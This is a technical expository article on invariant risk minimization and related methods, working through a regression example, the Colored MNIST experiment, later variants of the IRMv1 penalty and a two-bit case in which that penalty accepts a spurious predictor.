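# Invariant Learning Across Environments: IRM, Variance Penalties and Gradient Alignment

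## Environments, spurious correlations and invariant predictors

Invariant learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a model on data from several sources and look for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. The aim is a model that still works on data from a new source. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because it uses any correlation that lowers the error, whether or not the correlation holds elsewhere.

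The usual illustration is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show sand, so a network can classify nearly all its training pictures correctly by the colour of the ground. It then fails on a cow on a beach. This problem may not show up in the training error. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, describes how such a network can reach zero training error by sorting most pictures by colour and memorizing the few that break the pattern.

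Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, make the problem tractable by separating the data by environment, such as the country where a photograph was taken. Suppose 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, and camels stand on sand in the same proportions. The link between ground and animal is strong in both countries but varies in strength, while the shape of a cow stays the same. Shuffling equal-sized collections from the two countries together produces a link of 85%, and the difference between the countries can no longer be recovered. Such shuffling is routine. The makers of MNIST, the best-known set of handwritten digits, mixed the writers of the older NIST collection so that training and test data would resemble each other, which discarded the record of what varied from writer to writer.

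An *environment*, which many papers call a "domain", is one such source or condition of data collection, with its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. The *risk* of a predictor f in environment e, written R_e(f), is its expected loss there. Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which minimizes the average loss over the pooled training data. A *representation* Φ is the set of features that a model computes from its input before the last prediction step. That last step, w, is called the *classifier* even when Y is a number. A feature is *spurious* if its relation to the label changes between environments. The colour of the ground is spurious, and a model that relies on it has learned a *data bias*, a correlation in the training data that nobody expects to hold where the model will be used.

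Out-of-distribution performance, meaning performance in an environment unlike those used in training, needs its own yardstick. The common choice is the worst-case risk:

R_OOD(f) = the maximum of R_e(f) over all environments e in which someone might use the model.

Nobody has sampled most of these environments, and the criterion is demanding. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, use a version of the cow example in which the background matches the animal 95% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. A classifier that ignores the background is the right choice where that figure drops to 0%, but it discards useful evidence where the figure stays above 50%. Someone confident that the next environment will resemble the first two should probably keep the background as a predictor.

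### The regression example

Photographs are awkward to calculate with. Arjovsky and colleagues also give a problem with two inputs, one a cause of the target and one an effect of it, in which everything works out by hand:

- X1 is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance s.
- Y is X1 plus independent Gaussian noise of variance s.
- X2 is Y plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1.

There are two training environments, one with s = 10 and one with s = 20. The task is to predict Y with a weighted sum of the inputs, using squared error as the loss.

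Y can be regressed on X1, on X2, or on both. For a single input, the best weight is its covariance with Y divided by its variance. This is s/s = 1 for X1 and 2s/(2s + 1) for X2, since Y has variance 2s. When both inputs are used, they are estimates of Y with independent errors, whose variances are s for X1 and 1 for X2. The best combination weights each input in proportion to the inverse of its error variance, which gives 1/(s + 1) to X1 and s/(s + 1) to X2.

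| Regression | Weights at s = 10 | Weights at s = 20 | Risk at s = 10 | Risk at s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on X1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| on X2 | 20/21 | 40/41 | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| on both | 1/11 and 10/11 | 1/21 and 20/21 | 0.909 | 0.952 |
| on both, pooled data (ERM) | 1/16 and 15/16 | 1/16 and 15/16 | 0.918 | 0.957 |

Only the regression on X1 has the same coefficients in both environments, but it also has by far the highest risk. The last row follows from the one above it because every variance and covariance in the problem is linear in s, so pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments is equivalent to setting s to 15. ERM therefore puts nearly all its weight on the effect X2, and its average training risk is 15/16, compared with 15 for predicting Y by X1.

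Suppose an intervention holds X2 at a constant c, with s = 10. The ERM rule then has a risk of about 18.8 + 0.88c². At c = 0 this is worse than the risk of 10 from X1 alone. At c = 10 it is about 107, and at a million, the value that Arjovsky and colleagues suggest, it is near 880 billion. Any non-zero weight on X2 makes the risk grow without limit, and if X1 can also take arbitrary values, so does any weight on X1 other than 1. Provided the noise in Y stays bounded, "predict X1" is the only linear rule whose worst-case risk is finite. The ERM rule also does worse than X1 in an environment with s = 0.1 and all three equations intact, where its risk is 0.88 against 0.1 for X1.

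Minimizing the larger of the two training risks instead of their average does not remove the dependence on X2. No weighted sum of the inputs has a lower risk at s = 20 than at s = 10, so the solution is the one for s = 20, which puts a weight of 20/21 on X2, more than under ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues show more generally that, under standard regularity conditions, a solution of this robust problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. Reweighting the environments cannot produce a rule that ignores X2 if using X2 lowers the risk in every mixture of them.

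### Invariant predictors

X1 stands apart because the best way to predict from it is the same in both environments. Arjovsky and colleagues turn this property into a definition. A representation Φ yields an *invariant predictor* if a single classifier w is optimal on top of Φ in every environment, meaning that for each environment e, no classifier v gives a risk R_e(v∘Φ) lower than R_e(w∘Φ).

For the two commonest losses this comes down to a condition on averages. Take squared error and fix a value h of the representation. The expected loss of predicting w(h) there is

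Var(Y | Φ = h) + (E[Y | Φ = h] − w(h))²,

and the classifier controls only the second term, which vanishes when w(h) equals the conditional expectation of Y. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, leads to the same place. If the label is 1 with probability p at h, and the classifier gives it probability q, the expected loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its derivative in q is zero at q = p, and p is the conditional expectation of a label coded 0 or 1. So one classifier can be optimal in two environments exactly when E[Y | Φ = h] is the same in both, for every h that occurs in both. Where only one environment has data, the condition is empty.

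In the regression example, the expectation of Y given X1 = h is h in both environments, while the expectation given X2 = h is 20h/21 in one and 40h/41 in the other. Like X1, a constant representation gives an invariant predictor, because Y has mean 0 in both environments, but that predictor always outputs 0 and has risks of 20 and 40. Since a predictor can be invariant without using the inputs, invariant risk minimization (IRM) aims to find the invariant predictor with the lowest total training risk.

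### Three things one can hold fixed

In related work, "invariant" can mean that one of three distributions is equal across environments: that of the features, P(Φ); that of the features given the label, P(Φ | Y); or that of the label given the features, P(Y | Φ). An *invariant predictor* is invariant in the third sense, except that only the mean of the label given the features must be equal.

Much work on domain adaptation, where a model trained on one source has to work on another, aims for features that have the same distribution in both. This causes problems when the labels change in frequency. Arjovsky and colleagues consider two environments that differ only in that half the labels are positive in the first and nine-tenths in the second. If the features have the same distribution in both, so do the predictions. A classifier that is always right in the first environment therefore labels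 half the cases positive in the second, where it can be right at most 60% of the time. The paper's figure is 20%, which the arithmetic does not support. In the regression example, X1 itself does not have the same distribution in each environment, since its variance doubles.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) notes that when the label causes the inputs, it is natural to assume that P(X | Y) stays fixed while the label frequencies change. This is the motive for requiring features to have the same distribution given the label. The requirement can fail badly when the inputs also include a cause of the label, as in the regression example. Given Y, the effect X2 is Gaussian with mean Y and variance 1 in both training environments, while the cause X1 has variance 5 in one and 10 in the other. A method that imposes this requirement would keep X2 and discard X1, when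 it should do the opposite.

The remaining option is to match the label given the features across environments, either in its whole conditional distribution or only in its mean. X1 meets only the condition on means, because the mean of Y given X1 is the same in every environment but the variance around it is 10 in one and 20 in the other. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, notes that the condition on means, which underlies IRM, is strictly weaker than the condition on distributions. The older method from which IRM descends uses the condition on distributions.

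### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced invariant causal prediction, a method for finding causes, in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. It relies on an old observation about causal models in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus independent noise, and an intervention replaces some of these equations. If no intervention changes the equation for Y, then the distribution of Y given all its direct causes is the same in every environment, however much the causes shift. Peters and colleagues therefore look for sets of variables given which the distribution of Y is the same in every environment, and treat these as candidates for the set of direct causes.

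The faster version of the procedure fits a linear regression of Y on each subset S of the input variables, using the pooled data, and tests whether the residuals have equal means and equal variances in all environments. It then reports the variables common to every subset that passes. If the test wrongly rejects a truly invariant set at most 5% of the time, the set of true causes passes with probability at least 95%. Whenever that set passes, every reported variable is a true cause, because it must belong to all the passing subsets. The procedure may report no variables, but it will rarely report a false cause. The statistician doesn't need to know which variables the interventions affected.

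Peters and colleagues tested the method on real measurements of 6,170 yeast genes, taken from 160 normal samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They checked the predicted effects against deletions held out from the fit. The method predicted eight cause-and-effect pairs, and six were correct. Rival methods got one or two out of eight, and random guessing succeeds 9.2% of the time. Accuracy fell when the researchers accepted models that fitted less well, with nine of 21 predicted pairs correct.

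The guarantee also depends on a reliable test, and reliable tests are hard to find outside the linear case. Patel tried several tests on simulated data with strong interventions. Two natural designs, meant to reject the true causes 5% of the time, rejected them 49% and 100% of the time in the linear setting.

The number of subsets to test grows exponentially, since p variables have 2^p subsets. A school data set with 13 attributes gave Peters and colleagues 8,192 subsets, of which 1,565 passed, and 30 attributes would give over a billion. Capping the subset size or screening the variables first reduces the number, but Gu and colleagues prove that even for linear models and two environments, deciding whether any non-trivial invariant subset exists is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for all cases almost certainly does not exist. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from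 Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) avoids full enumeration with an optimizer that discards whole groups of subsets at a time and certifies how close its answer is to the best. This speeds up many practical cases but can still take exponential time. Searching over subsets of the inputs is also of little use for photographs, because no fixed subset of pixels corresponds to an object such as a cow.

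### How far invariance reveals causes

The link between invariance and causation depends on interventions leaving the equation for Y unchanged, including its noise. The regression example breaks this assumption, because the noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. With unlimited data, invariant causal prediction would reject all four subsets of the inputs, including the correct one, and identify no causes. With a thousand observations per environment, it would probably do worse and report X2, an effect of Y, as its cause. The test easily detects that the variance of the residuals from X1 doubles. But the residual variance differs by only about 2% for X2 and 4% for both inputs, while a ratio of two sample variances typically varies by about 6% from sampling alone. The test would therefore probably accept {X2} and {X1, X2}, which have only X2 in common.

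Arjovsky and colleagues therefore permit a wider class of interventions. The noise in Y may vary within a finite range, but the expectation of Y given its direct causes must stay the same. They state that, under this assumption, a predictor is invariant across *all* permitted environments if and only if it uses just the direct causes of Y, and that this predictor also has the lowest worst-case risk.

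But a training set holds only a few of the permitted environments, and the result depends on which ones. Suppose the noise in Y has variance 10 in both training environments and only the variance of X1 changes, from 10 to 20. Invariant causal prediction now works, given enough data, but the condition on means no longer excludes X2, the effect of Y. The best weights on X1 and X2 together are 1/11 and 10/11 in both environments, so this predictor counts as invariant. Its risk of 0.909 is far lower than that of X1 alone, but it would still fail if someone intervened on X2.

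Patel gives general conditions that determine which sets of variables are invariant, meaning that the whole conditional distribution of Y given the set is the same in every environment. Suppose that no environment alters the equation for Y, and that this distribution differs between some pair of environments whenever the set contains a direct or indirect effect of Y or omits a direct cause. Then the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and none of the effects. The direct causes are the smallest such set, but usually not the only one, because adding an irrelevant variable preserves invariance. The altered regression example violates the condition on effects because no environment disturbs the path from Y to X2.

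Zhang and colleagues give a case in which both requirements fail. Y has two direct causes, X1 and X3, and one effect, X4. X2 causes X3. Across three environments, interventions act only on X1 and X2. Six sets of variables are invariant by their criterion, which requires equal regression coefficients and equal risks. Three of these sets include the effect X4, and two omit the direct cause X3, because X2 can substitute for X3 as long as no intervention changes how X3 depends on X2.

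The causes that can be identified from the data thus depend on which environments were collected. Lopez-Paz, who co-invented IRM, acknowledges that there is no recipe for choosing environments and considers this one of the central obstacles to out-of-distribution generalization.

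## Invariant risk minimization and the Colored MNIST experiment

Once someone has chosen the environments, finding the best invariant predictor is an optimization problem. Arjovsky and colleagues state it as follows:

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no classifier v gives R_e(v∘Φ) < R_e(w∘Φ).

The first line alone is ERM with equal weight on each environment, and the second defines an invariant predictor. In the regression example, only two linear predictors satisfy the constraint, one that always predicts 0 and one that predicts X1. IRM selects the one that predicts X1 because its risk is lower.

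The constraint makes the problem hard because it contains a separate optimization for each environment. Checking whether a network's features satisfy it requires training a classifier to its optimum in every environment, comparing the results, and repeating this after each change to the features. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out another difficulty: every correlation in a finite sample contains some noise, so very probably no predictor satisfies the constraint exactly. With a thousand observations per environment, for example, the regression of Y on X1 has a slope of 1 give or take 0.03, so the two environments will almost never give exactly the same slope.

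### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues reach a practical method in several steps. They first move the constraint into the objective and minimize

Σ_e [R_e(w∘Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e)],

where D measures how far w is from being the best classifier in environment e, and λ is the penalty weight. At λ = 0 this is ERM.

An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and the environment's best classifier. For a linear classifier and squared error, that classifier has a formula, E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹E[ΦY], so nobody has to train it. But the distance behaves badly. Take the regression example with the representation Φ = (X1, cX2) and the classifier w = (1, 0), which predicts X1. The number c controls how much of the spurious input remains in the representation, and the right value is 0. For any other c, the best classifier is (1/(s + 1), s/((s + 1)c)), and its squared distance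 from w is

(s/(s + 1))² · (1 + 1/c²).

At s = 10, this distance penalty is 1.65 for c = 1 and about 8,300 for c = 0.01, because the best classifier needs a larger coefficient as the feature shrinks. At c = 0, the feature is gone and the penalty drops to zero. Gradient descent from c = 1 would therefore move away from the right answer, c = 0, since the penalty falls as c grows. The paper describes the penalty as approaching zero for large c, but by this formula it levels off near 0.83. Adding strong regularization to the regression does not remove the problem.

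The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, and one can avoid it. A classifier is the best one in environment e exactly when it solves the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], so D can measure how badly w violates them:

D(w, Φ, e) = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖².

With the same Φ and w, this equals s²c², or 100c² at s = 10, which is a parabola in c with its minimum at c = 0.

Training could still shrink this penalty toward zero without making the predictor any more invariant. Dividing all the features by 1,000 and multiplying the classifier by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same, but it shrinks both sides of the normal equations by a factor of 1,000 and the penalty by a factor of a million. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing the classifier w at some non-zero value and learning only Φ. This excludes no predictors, because any invertible change to the classifier can be made in the representation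 instead.

Even w = (1, 0, …, 0) is allowed, although it ignores every feature except the first. It seems odd that one feature should be enough to check for invariance, but a theorem in the paper shows that it is, for linear models and convex differentiable risks. Let v = Φᵀw be the weights that the whole predictor puts on the inputs. Then v is an invariant predictor for some linear representation if and only if

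vᵀ∇R_e(v) = 0 in every environment e.

If w is optimal on top of Φ, then the derivative of the risk with respect to w, Φ∇R_e(v), is zero, and multiplying it by wᵀ gives the condition. The converse uses the representation with the single feature vᵀx and the classifier 1. The condition then means that the risk has zero slope at 1, so 1 is optimal if the risk is convex.

The quantity vᵀ∇R_e(v) is the rate at which the risk changes when one multiplies every prediction by a number w and moves w away from 1. So Φ can be the entire predictor, and the classifier can be the number 1. Written for a general loss and a possibly nonlinear Φ, this gives IRMv1:

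minimize over Φ: Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ · (d/dw R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)²].

If the model has several outputs, the same w multiplies all of them. For squared error the derivative is 2E[(Φ(X) − Y)Φ(X)], which vanishes when the errors are uncorrelated with the predictions. For a binary classifier with cross-entropy loss it is E[(p − Y)h], where h is the model's output before it is converted to a probability p. Multiplying h by a number above 1 makes the model more confident in every prediction. IRMv1 therefore penalizes a classifier that is overconfident overall in one environment and underconfident overall in another.

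This check is weaker than the original constraint, which compares w with every possible classifier, not only with multiples of itself. Kamath and colleagues prove that every invariant predictor passes it, but predictors that are not invariant can pass too. Arjovsky and colleagues knew of one such case, the predictor "always 0", which has no penalty even if the average of Y differs between environments. They expected the risk term to reject it. Some other false solutions do survive both terms, a possibility they left open. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, add that a zero derivative may mark a maximum if the risk is not convex in w. This matters when w is a set of network weights, but not when w is a single multiplier and the loss is convex.

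### Estimating the penalty from minibatches

When a network trains on small random batches, the derivative g computed from a batch is a noisy estimate of the true derivative. The expectation of g² is the square of the true derivative plus the variance of g, so g² is too large on average. To avoid this bias, Arjovsky and colleagues draw two independent batches from the same environment and multiply their derivatives. The expectation of the product is the square of the true derivative, although a single product can be negative. Their sample program shuffles the data from each environment, splits them into two halves and multiplies the two average derivatives.

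In the regression example, this correction changes which predictor has the lower penalty. For "predict X1", the true derivative is zero in both environments, but a single observation's contribution has a variance of 4s². With batches of 100, simple squaring would therefore give a penalty of 4 at s = 10 and 16 at s = 20, or 20 in total. The ERM rule has a true penalty of 0.69, which noise would raise only to about 2.9 because the rule's errors are much smaller. Simple squaring would thus penalize the invariant predictor about seven times as heavily as the spurious one.

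### The regression example under IRMv1

Consider the predictor aX1 + bX2. Its derivative in an environment with variance s is

2[s(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b²].

In a single environment, the predictors with zero penalty form an ellipse in the plane of a and b. The ellipse passes through "always 0", "predict X1" and that environment's least-squares solution, so one environment cannot separate X1 from the effect X2. With two environments, the bracket must vanish for two values of s, which forces b² = 0 and then a² = a. The ellipses for s = 10 and s = 20 therefore touch only at (0, 0), which is "always 0", and (1, 0), which is "predict X1". "Always 0" has twice the risk of "predict X1", so two environments suffice here.

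They are enough because the noise in Y differs between them. In the altered example, where only the variance of X1 changes, IRMv1 would choose, at any penalty weight, the predictor that relies on X2.

In the original example the penalty vanishes at the right answer, but the minimum of IRMv1 reaches that answer only in the limit. Solving for the lowest value of the objective gives these predictors:

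| Penalty weight λ | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Average training risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 11.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.026 | 14.2 |
| limit | 1 | 0 | 15 |

Convergence is slow because a small weight b on X2 lowers the risk in proportion to b but raises the penalty only in proportion to b⁴. When λ is large, it must increase roughly a thousandfold to cut the weight on X2 to a tenth. At λ = 1,000,000, an intervention that holds X2 at a million would still cause a risk of about 700 million, compared with 880 billion for ERM. The worst-case risk remains infinite at every finite λ. The sample program multiplies the risk term by 0.00001, which is equivalent to setting λ to 100,000.

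The objective is also non-convex. At large λ it has local minima close to "always 0", and gradient descent can stop there with about twice the risk of X1. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the result depends on where training starts.

### The guarantee for linear models

The regression example has only two inputs, already separated into a cause and an effect of the target. The paper's main theorem covers a more general linear problem. The target is Y = γᵀZ1 + ε, where Z1 is a vector of hidden variables and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z1. A second hidden vector, Z2, may be correlated with both Z1 and ε in a way that changes between environments. The learner observes only X, a vector of d linear mixtures of Z1 and Z2, and some linear map can recover Z1 from X. The theorem does not require Gaussian data or a causal graph.

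Suppose that Φ is a linear representation of rank r, so that it keeps r independent combinations of the inputs. The theorem says that if the training environments are diverse enough, Φ gives an invariant predictor across them if and only if it does so across all environments of this kind. For diversity, the paper requires about

d − r + d/r

training environments in "linear general position". This means that for every non-zero vector x, the vectors E_e[XXᵀ]x − E_e[Xε], one from each environment e, span more than d − r dimensions. The statement of the theorem asks for "at least" this number of environments, while the underlying assumption asks for "more than" it, and the proof uses the stricter version. Given enough environments, almost every choice of the matrices E_e[XXᵀ] meets the condition.

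The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a predictor satisfies the normal equations in every training environment but differs from the true one by a non-zero vector x. Then Φ must map each environment's vector E_e[XXᵀ]x − E_e[Xε] to zero. But Φ has rank r, so it maps only a (d − r)-dimensional subspace to zero, and these vectors span more than d − r dimensions.

With 20 inputs, the formula gives 39 environments for a representation of rank 1 and 12 for rank 10. The number is smaller at higher rank because the representation can discard fewer of the differences between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call the result pessimistic, and the regression example supports this view. In that example, the condition for rank 1 fails however many values of s one collects, because 2X1 − X2 is uncorrelated with Y at every s. The best classifier on that feature is therefore 0 in all the training environments,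 though it would not be after an intervention on X2. The only predictor this allows is "always 0", which the risk term rules out, so IRM finds X1 even though the theorem's condition fails. Later work proved that in other problems, too few environments can leave a spurious predictor with no penalty.

The theorem does not extend to neural networks. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to show that each environment also removes one degree of freedom from the set of possible solutions in the nonlinear case, but they could not find the right version of "general position" or prove that it nearly always holds.

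Invariant Risk Minimization also tests the linear method on a larger regression example, with ten causes and ten effects of the target. Some versions added a hidden variable that influenced everything, or mixed the inputs so that no single input was a cause. IRMv1 had three training environments, far fewer than the 12 or more that the theorem assumes. It estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight versions, and its errors were often orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction rejected most of the inputs, including true causes. The researchers chose the penalty weight by checking performance in one of the three training environments, without using test data.

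### Colored MNIST

For a nonlinear test, Arjovsky and colleagues built a data set in which they knew exactly which feature was spurious. Colored MNIST adds colour to the handwritten digits of MNIST and reduces the task to two classes:

1. An image gets the preliminary label 0 if it shows a digit from 0 to 4, and 1 if it shows a digit from 5 to 9.
2. A random 25% of the labels are flipped, which gives the final label.
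3. The image is coloured red for label 1 and green for label 0, except in a random fraction of cases that get the other colour. The fraction is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

The design needs label noise because without it a network could classify every image correctly by its digit and would gain little from using the colour. The noise limits the digit to predicting the label 75% of the time in every environment, while the colour predicts it 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time at test. When the digit and colour disagree in the pooled training data, the colour is right about 65% of the time, so the rule with the fewest training errors predicts from the colour alone.

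The IRMv1 penalty can detect this. A colour-only classifier fitted to the pooled data predicts with 85% confidence, which is too high in the first environment and too low in the second. The derivatives in its penalty are about 0.087 and −0.087. A digit-only classifier predicts with 75% confidence and is right 75% of the time in both environments, so its derivatives are zero. But the colour classifier has a lower cross-entropy loss, 0.42 against 0.56, and its penalty is small, so the IRMv1 objective is lower for the digit classifier only if λ is greater than about 19.

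Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks ten times with each method and reported these accuracies:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM (trained with IRMv1) | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
| Ideal invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM does far worse than random guessing at test. Its training accuracy is above 85%, the expected accuracy of the best rule based on colour and digit, so the network probably memorized some of the randomly flipped labels. IRM's accuracy is about 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher at test. IRM is still less accurate than the grayscale model, which receives no colour information, and the four-point gap between its training and test accuracy suggests that it still depends somewhat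 on colour. A rule that followed the colour in one case out of twenty and the digit in the rest would have a gap of about this size.

The researchers also plotted how often the label was 1 at each value of the model's output. For an invariant predictor, this curve is the same in every environment. The curves for IRM were closer together than those for ERM but separated at extreme outputs. The researchers attributed this separation to the small number of images there.

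The experiment shows that a penalty computed from two training environments can make a network rely less on a feature that dominates the training data. It is weaker evidence that this can be done without knowing the test environment. Kamath and colleagues point out that the IRM settings came from a random search that kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training *and test* environments, while the ERM settings were arbitrary. They also know of no principled way to choose λ. When they repeated the experiment with squared error and 100 random settings for each method, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But when they selected the IRMv1 network by its objective on the training environments, with λ at a million, its test loss was notably worse than that of a model that always outputs 0.

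Colored MNIST also does not show that IRM has the right kind of invariance. Digits and labels have the same frequencies in every environment, so the distribution of digit shapes given the label is also fixed. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that a method that matches the distribution of features given the label across environments could in principle do equally well here, although it would discard the cause X1 in the regression example.

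### Later versions of the penalty

IRMv1 has two obvious weak points, the restriction to a linear classifier and the choice of λ. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) avoids both by dropping the gradient penalty. Each environment has its own classifier, and the average of these classifiers makes all predictions. The environments are players in a game, and each adjusts only its own classifier to lower its own risk. The game is at a Nash equilibrium when no player can lower its risk by changing its classifier alone.

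The averages at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. A player can then move the average to any allowed classifier by choosing its own classifier to offset the others. No player can gain from such a move at equilibrium, so the average must already be optimal in every environment. The proof also covers nonlinear classifiers.

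In the regression example, two players who share only the feature X1 are at equilibrium whenever their weights average 1. If they share both inputs, no equilibrium exists. One player moves the average weight on X2 to 0.909 and the other moves it back to 0.952, while the gap between their own weights grows without limit.

Similar oscillations appear with real networks. On a version of Colored MNIST with pictures of clothing, the accuracy of the average classifier swung between about 88%, when it relied on colour, and 75%, when it hardly used colour. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training in the low phase, at an accuracy threshold they set after looking at the curve. The method thus removes the need to choose λ but requires choosing when to stop, which also draws on knowledge of which feature is spurious. On Colored MNIST itself, the game was less accurate than IRM but more stable, with a test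 accuracy of 59.9% ± 2.7 against 62.8% ± 9.6 in the same experiments. A variant that also learned the representation reached only 49.1%.

Lai and Wang keep the gradient penalty but change its form. They interpret it as a total variation, a measure from image processing of how much a function changes over its domain. IRMv1 averages the squares of the environments' derivatives, and they propose squaring the average of the absolute values instead. In image restoration, using absolute values removes noise while preserving sharp edges, and they expect a similar benefit for risks that vary between environments. The change affects how heavily a few large derivatives count, but the same predictors have no penalty, since both versions are zero only if every derivative is zero. In the regression example, the predictors with no penalty are still "always 0" and "predict X1".

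In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025) learn the penalty weight λ instead of fixing it in advance. A second network takes the model's parameters as input and outputs λ. They train this network to maximize the penalty term while training the model to minimize the whole objective. The method did better than the fixed-weight version in most of their tests, though often only slightly. On a set of celebrity photographs where smiling was correlated with gender, mean accuracy at recognizing smiles rose from 77.5% to 79.5%, a gain of about one standard deviation. Their version of Colored MNIST has ten classes and coloured backgrounds, so its results are not comparable with those in the table above.

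The most recent version deals with differences between examples within an environment. An average derivative can be near zero because large positive and negative contributions cancel, and a few difficult examples hardly affect it. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to give more weight to difficult examples within each environment, and uses these weights to compute both the risk and the penalty. In the hardest of three synthetic tests, accuracy on the worst group of examples was 68.4%, compared with 60.5% when only the risk was weighted. In the easiest test, the difference was about three percentage points.

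## The two-bit problem: what the IRMv1 penalty wrongly accepts

The penalty and risk term of IRMv1 together fail to rule out some predictors that are not invariant. Kamath and colleagues show this with a problem small enough to solve by hand, in which two bits replace the images of Colored MNIST.

The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first bit, X1, represents the digit's shape and has the opposite sign to Y with probability α, which is the same in every environment. The second bit, X2, represents the colour and has the opposite sign to Y with probability β, which changes between environments and is 0.9 in the test environment. The two sign flips are independent of each other. The loss is half the squared error.

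A predictor here is a list of four numbers, one for each combination of the two bits. The best solutions are odd, meaning that flipping both bits flips the sign of the output, so two numbers are enough to describe each solution.

### One success and one failure

The first case uses the rates of the original Colored MNIST, with α = 0.25 for shape and β = 0.1 and 0.2 for colour in the two training environments. The "limit of IRMv1" is the predictor that IRMv1 approaches as the penalty weight λ grows.

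| Predictor | Output at X1 = 1, X2 = 1 | Output at X1 = 1, X2 = −1 | Average training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.89 | −0.31 | 0.218 | 0.98 |
| Exact IRM | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Limit of IRMv1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

When the bits disagree, ERM predicts from the colour, which is the more reliable bit in training. IRMv1 correctly ignores the colour, as does exact IRM.

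In the second case, shape predicts the label better than in the first case, with α = 0.1, and colour predicts it worse, with β = 0.2 and 0.25. This looks easier, since the invariant feature is now also the more accurate one.

| Predictor | Output at X1 = 1, X2 = 1 | Output at X1 = 1, X2 = −1 | Average training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.156 | 0.30 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.180 | 0.18 |
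| Limit of IRMv1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.159 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 now does worse than ERM. (Kamath and colleagues report ERM's test loss as 0.28, but that is its loss when the colour disagrees 80% of the time. At 90% it is 0.30.) The ERM predictor is 0.69·X1 + 0.25·X2 and the limit of IRMv1 is 0.63·X1 + 0.33·X2, so the penalty has moved weight from the shape (X1) to the colour (X2).

### Why the gradient condition accepts it

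Every odd function of two bits has the form aX1 + bX2. Write u = 1 − 2α for the correlation of the shape with the label, and v = 1 − 2β for that of the colour. The IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment when

a² + b² + 2abuv = au + bv.

As in the regression example, this is an ellipse through "always 0". Subtracting the equation for one environment from the equation for another, with a different v, leaves

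b(2au − 1) = 0.

If b = 0, then a is either 0 or u, which gives "always 0" and the exact IRM predictor. If the other factor is zero instead, then a = 1/(2u) and b² = 1/2 − 1/(4u²), which gives two more solutions, one with a positive weight on the colour and one with a negative weight.

These extra solutions are real only if u² is above 1/2, which happens when the shape disagrees with the label less than about 14.6% or more than about 85.4% of the time. At α = 0.25 they do not exist, which is why IRMv1 succeeds in the first case. At α = 0.1 they are 0.625·X1 ± 0.331·X2. The solution with the plus sign has the lowest training loss of all four, so IRMv1 selects it over the invariant predictor.

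This predictor passes because two errors cancel. When the bits agree, it outputs 0.956, which is overconfident because the true average of the label is 0.946 in the first training environment and 0.929 in the second. When the bits disagree, it outputs 0.294, which is underconfident because the true averages are 0.385 and 0.5. A single multiplier cannot lower the first output and raise the second. In both environments, the benefit of shrinking the first output exactly offsets the harm of shrinking the second, so the derivative is zero. Exact IRM allows any function of the output as a classifier, including one that corrects the two values separately, so it rejects this predictor.

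Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, attribute the problem to the form of the constraint. Exact IRM requires E[Y | f] to equal f at every value of f in every environment, so E[Y | f] is the same across environments. The linear version requires only the averaged condition E[fY] = E[f²]. Because E[f²] can differ between environments, this condition doesn't hold anything constant across them. They found the same pattern of four solutions in a regression on angles, where most runs of gradient descent did not end at the invariant optimum.

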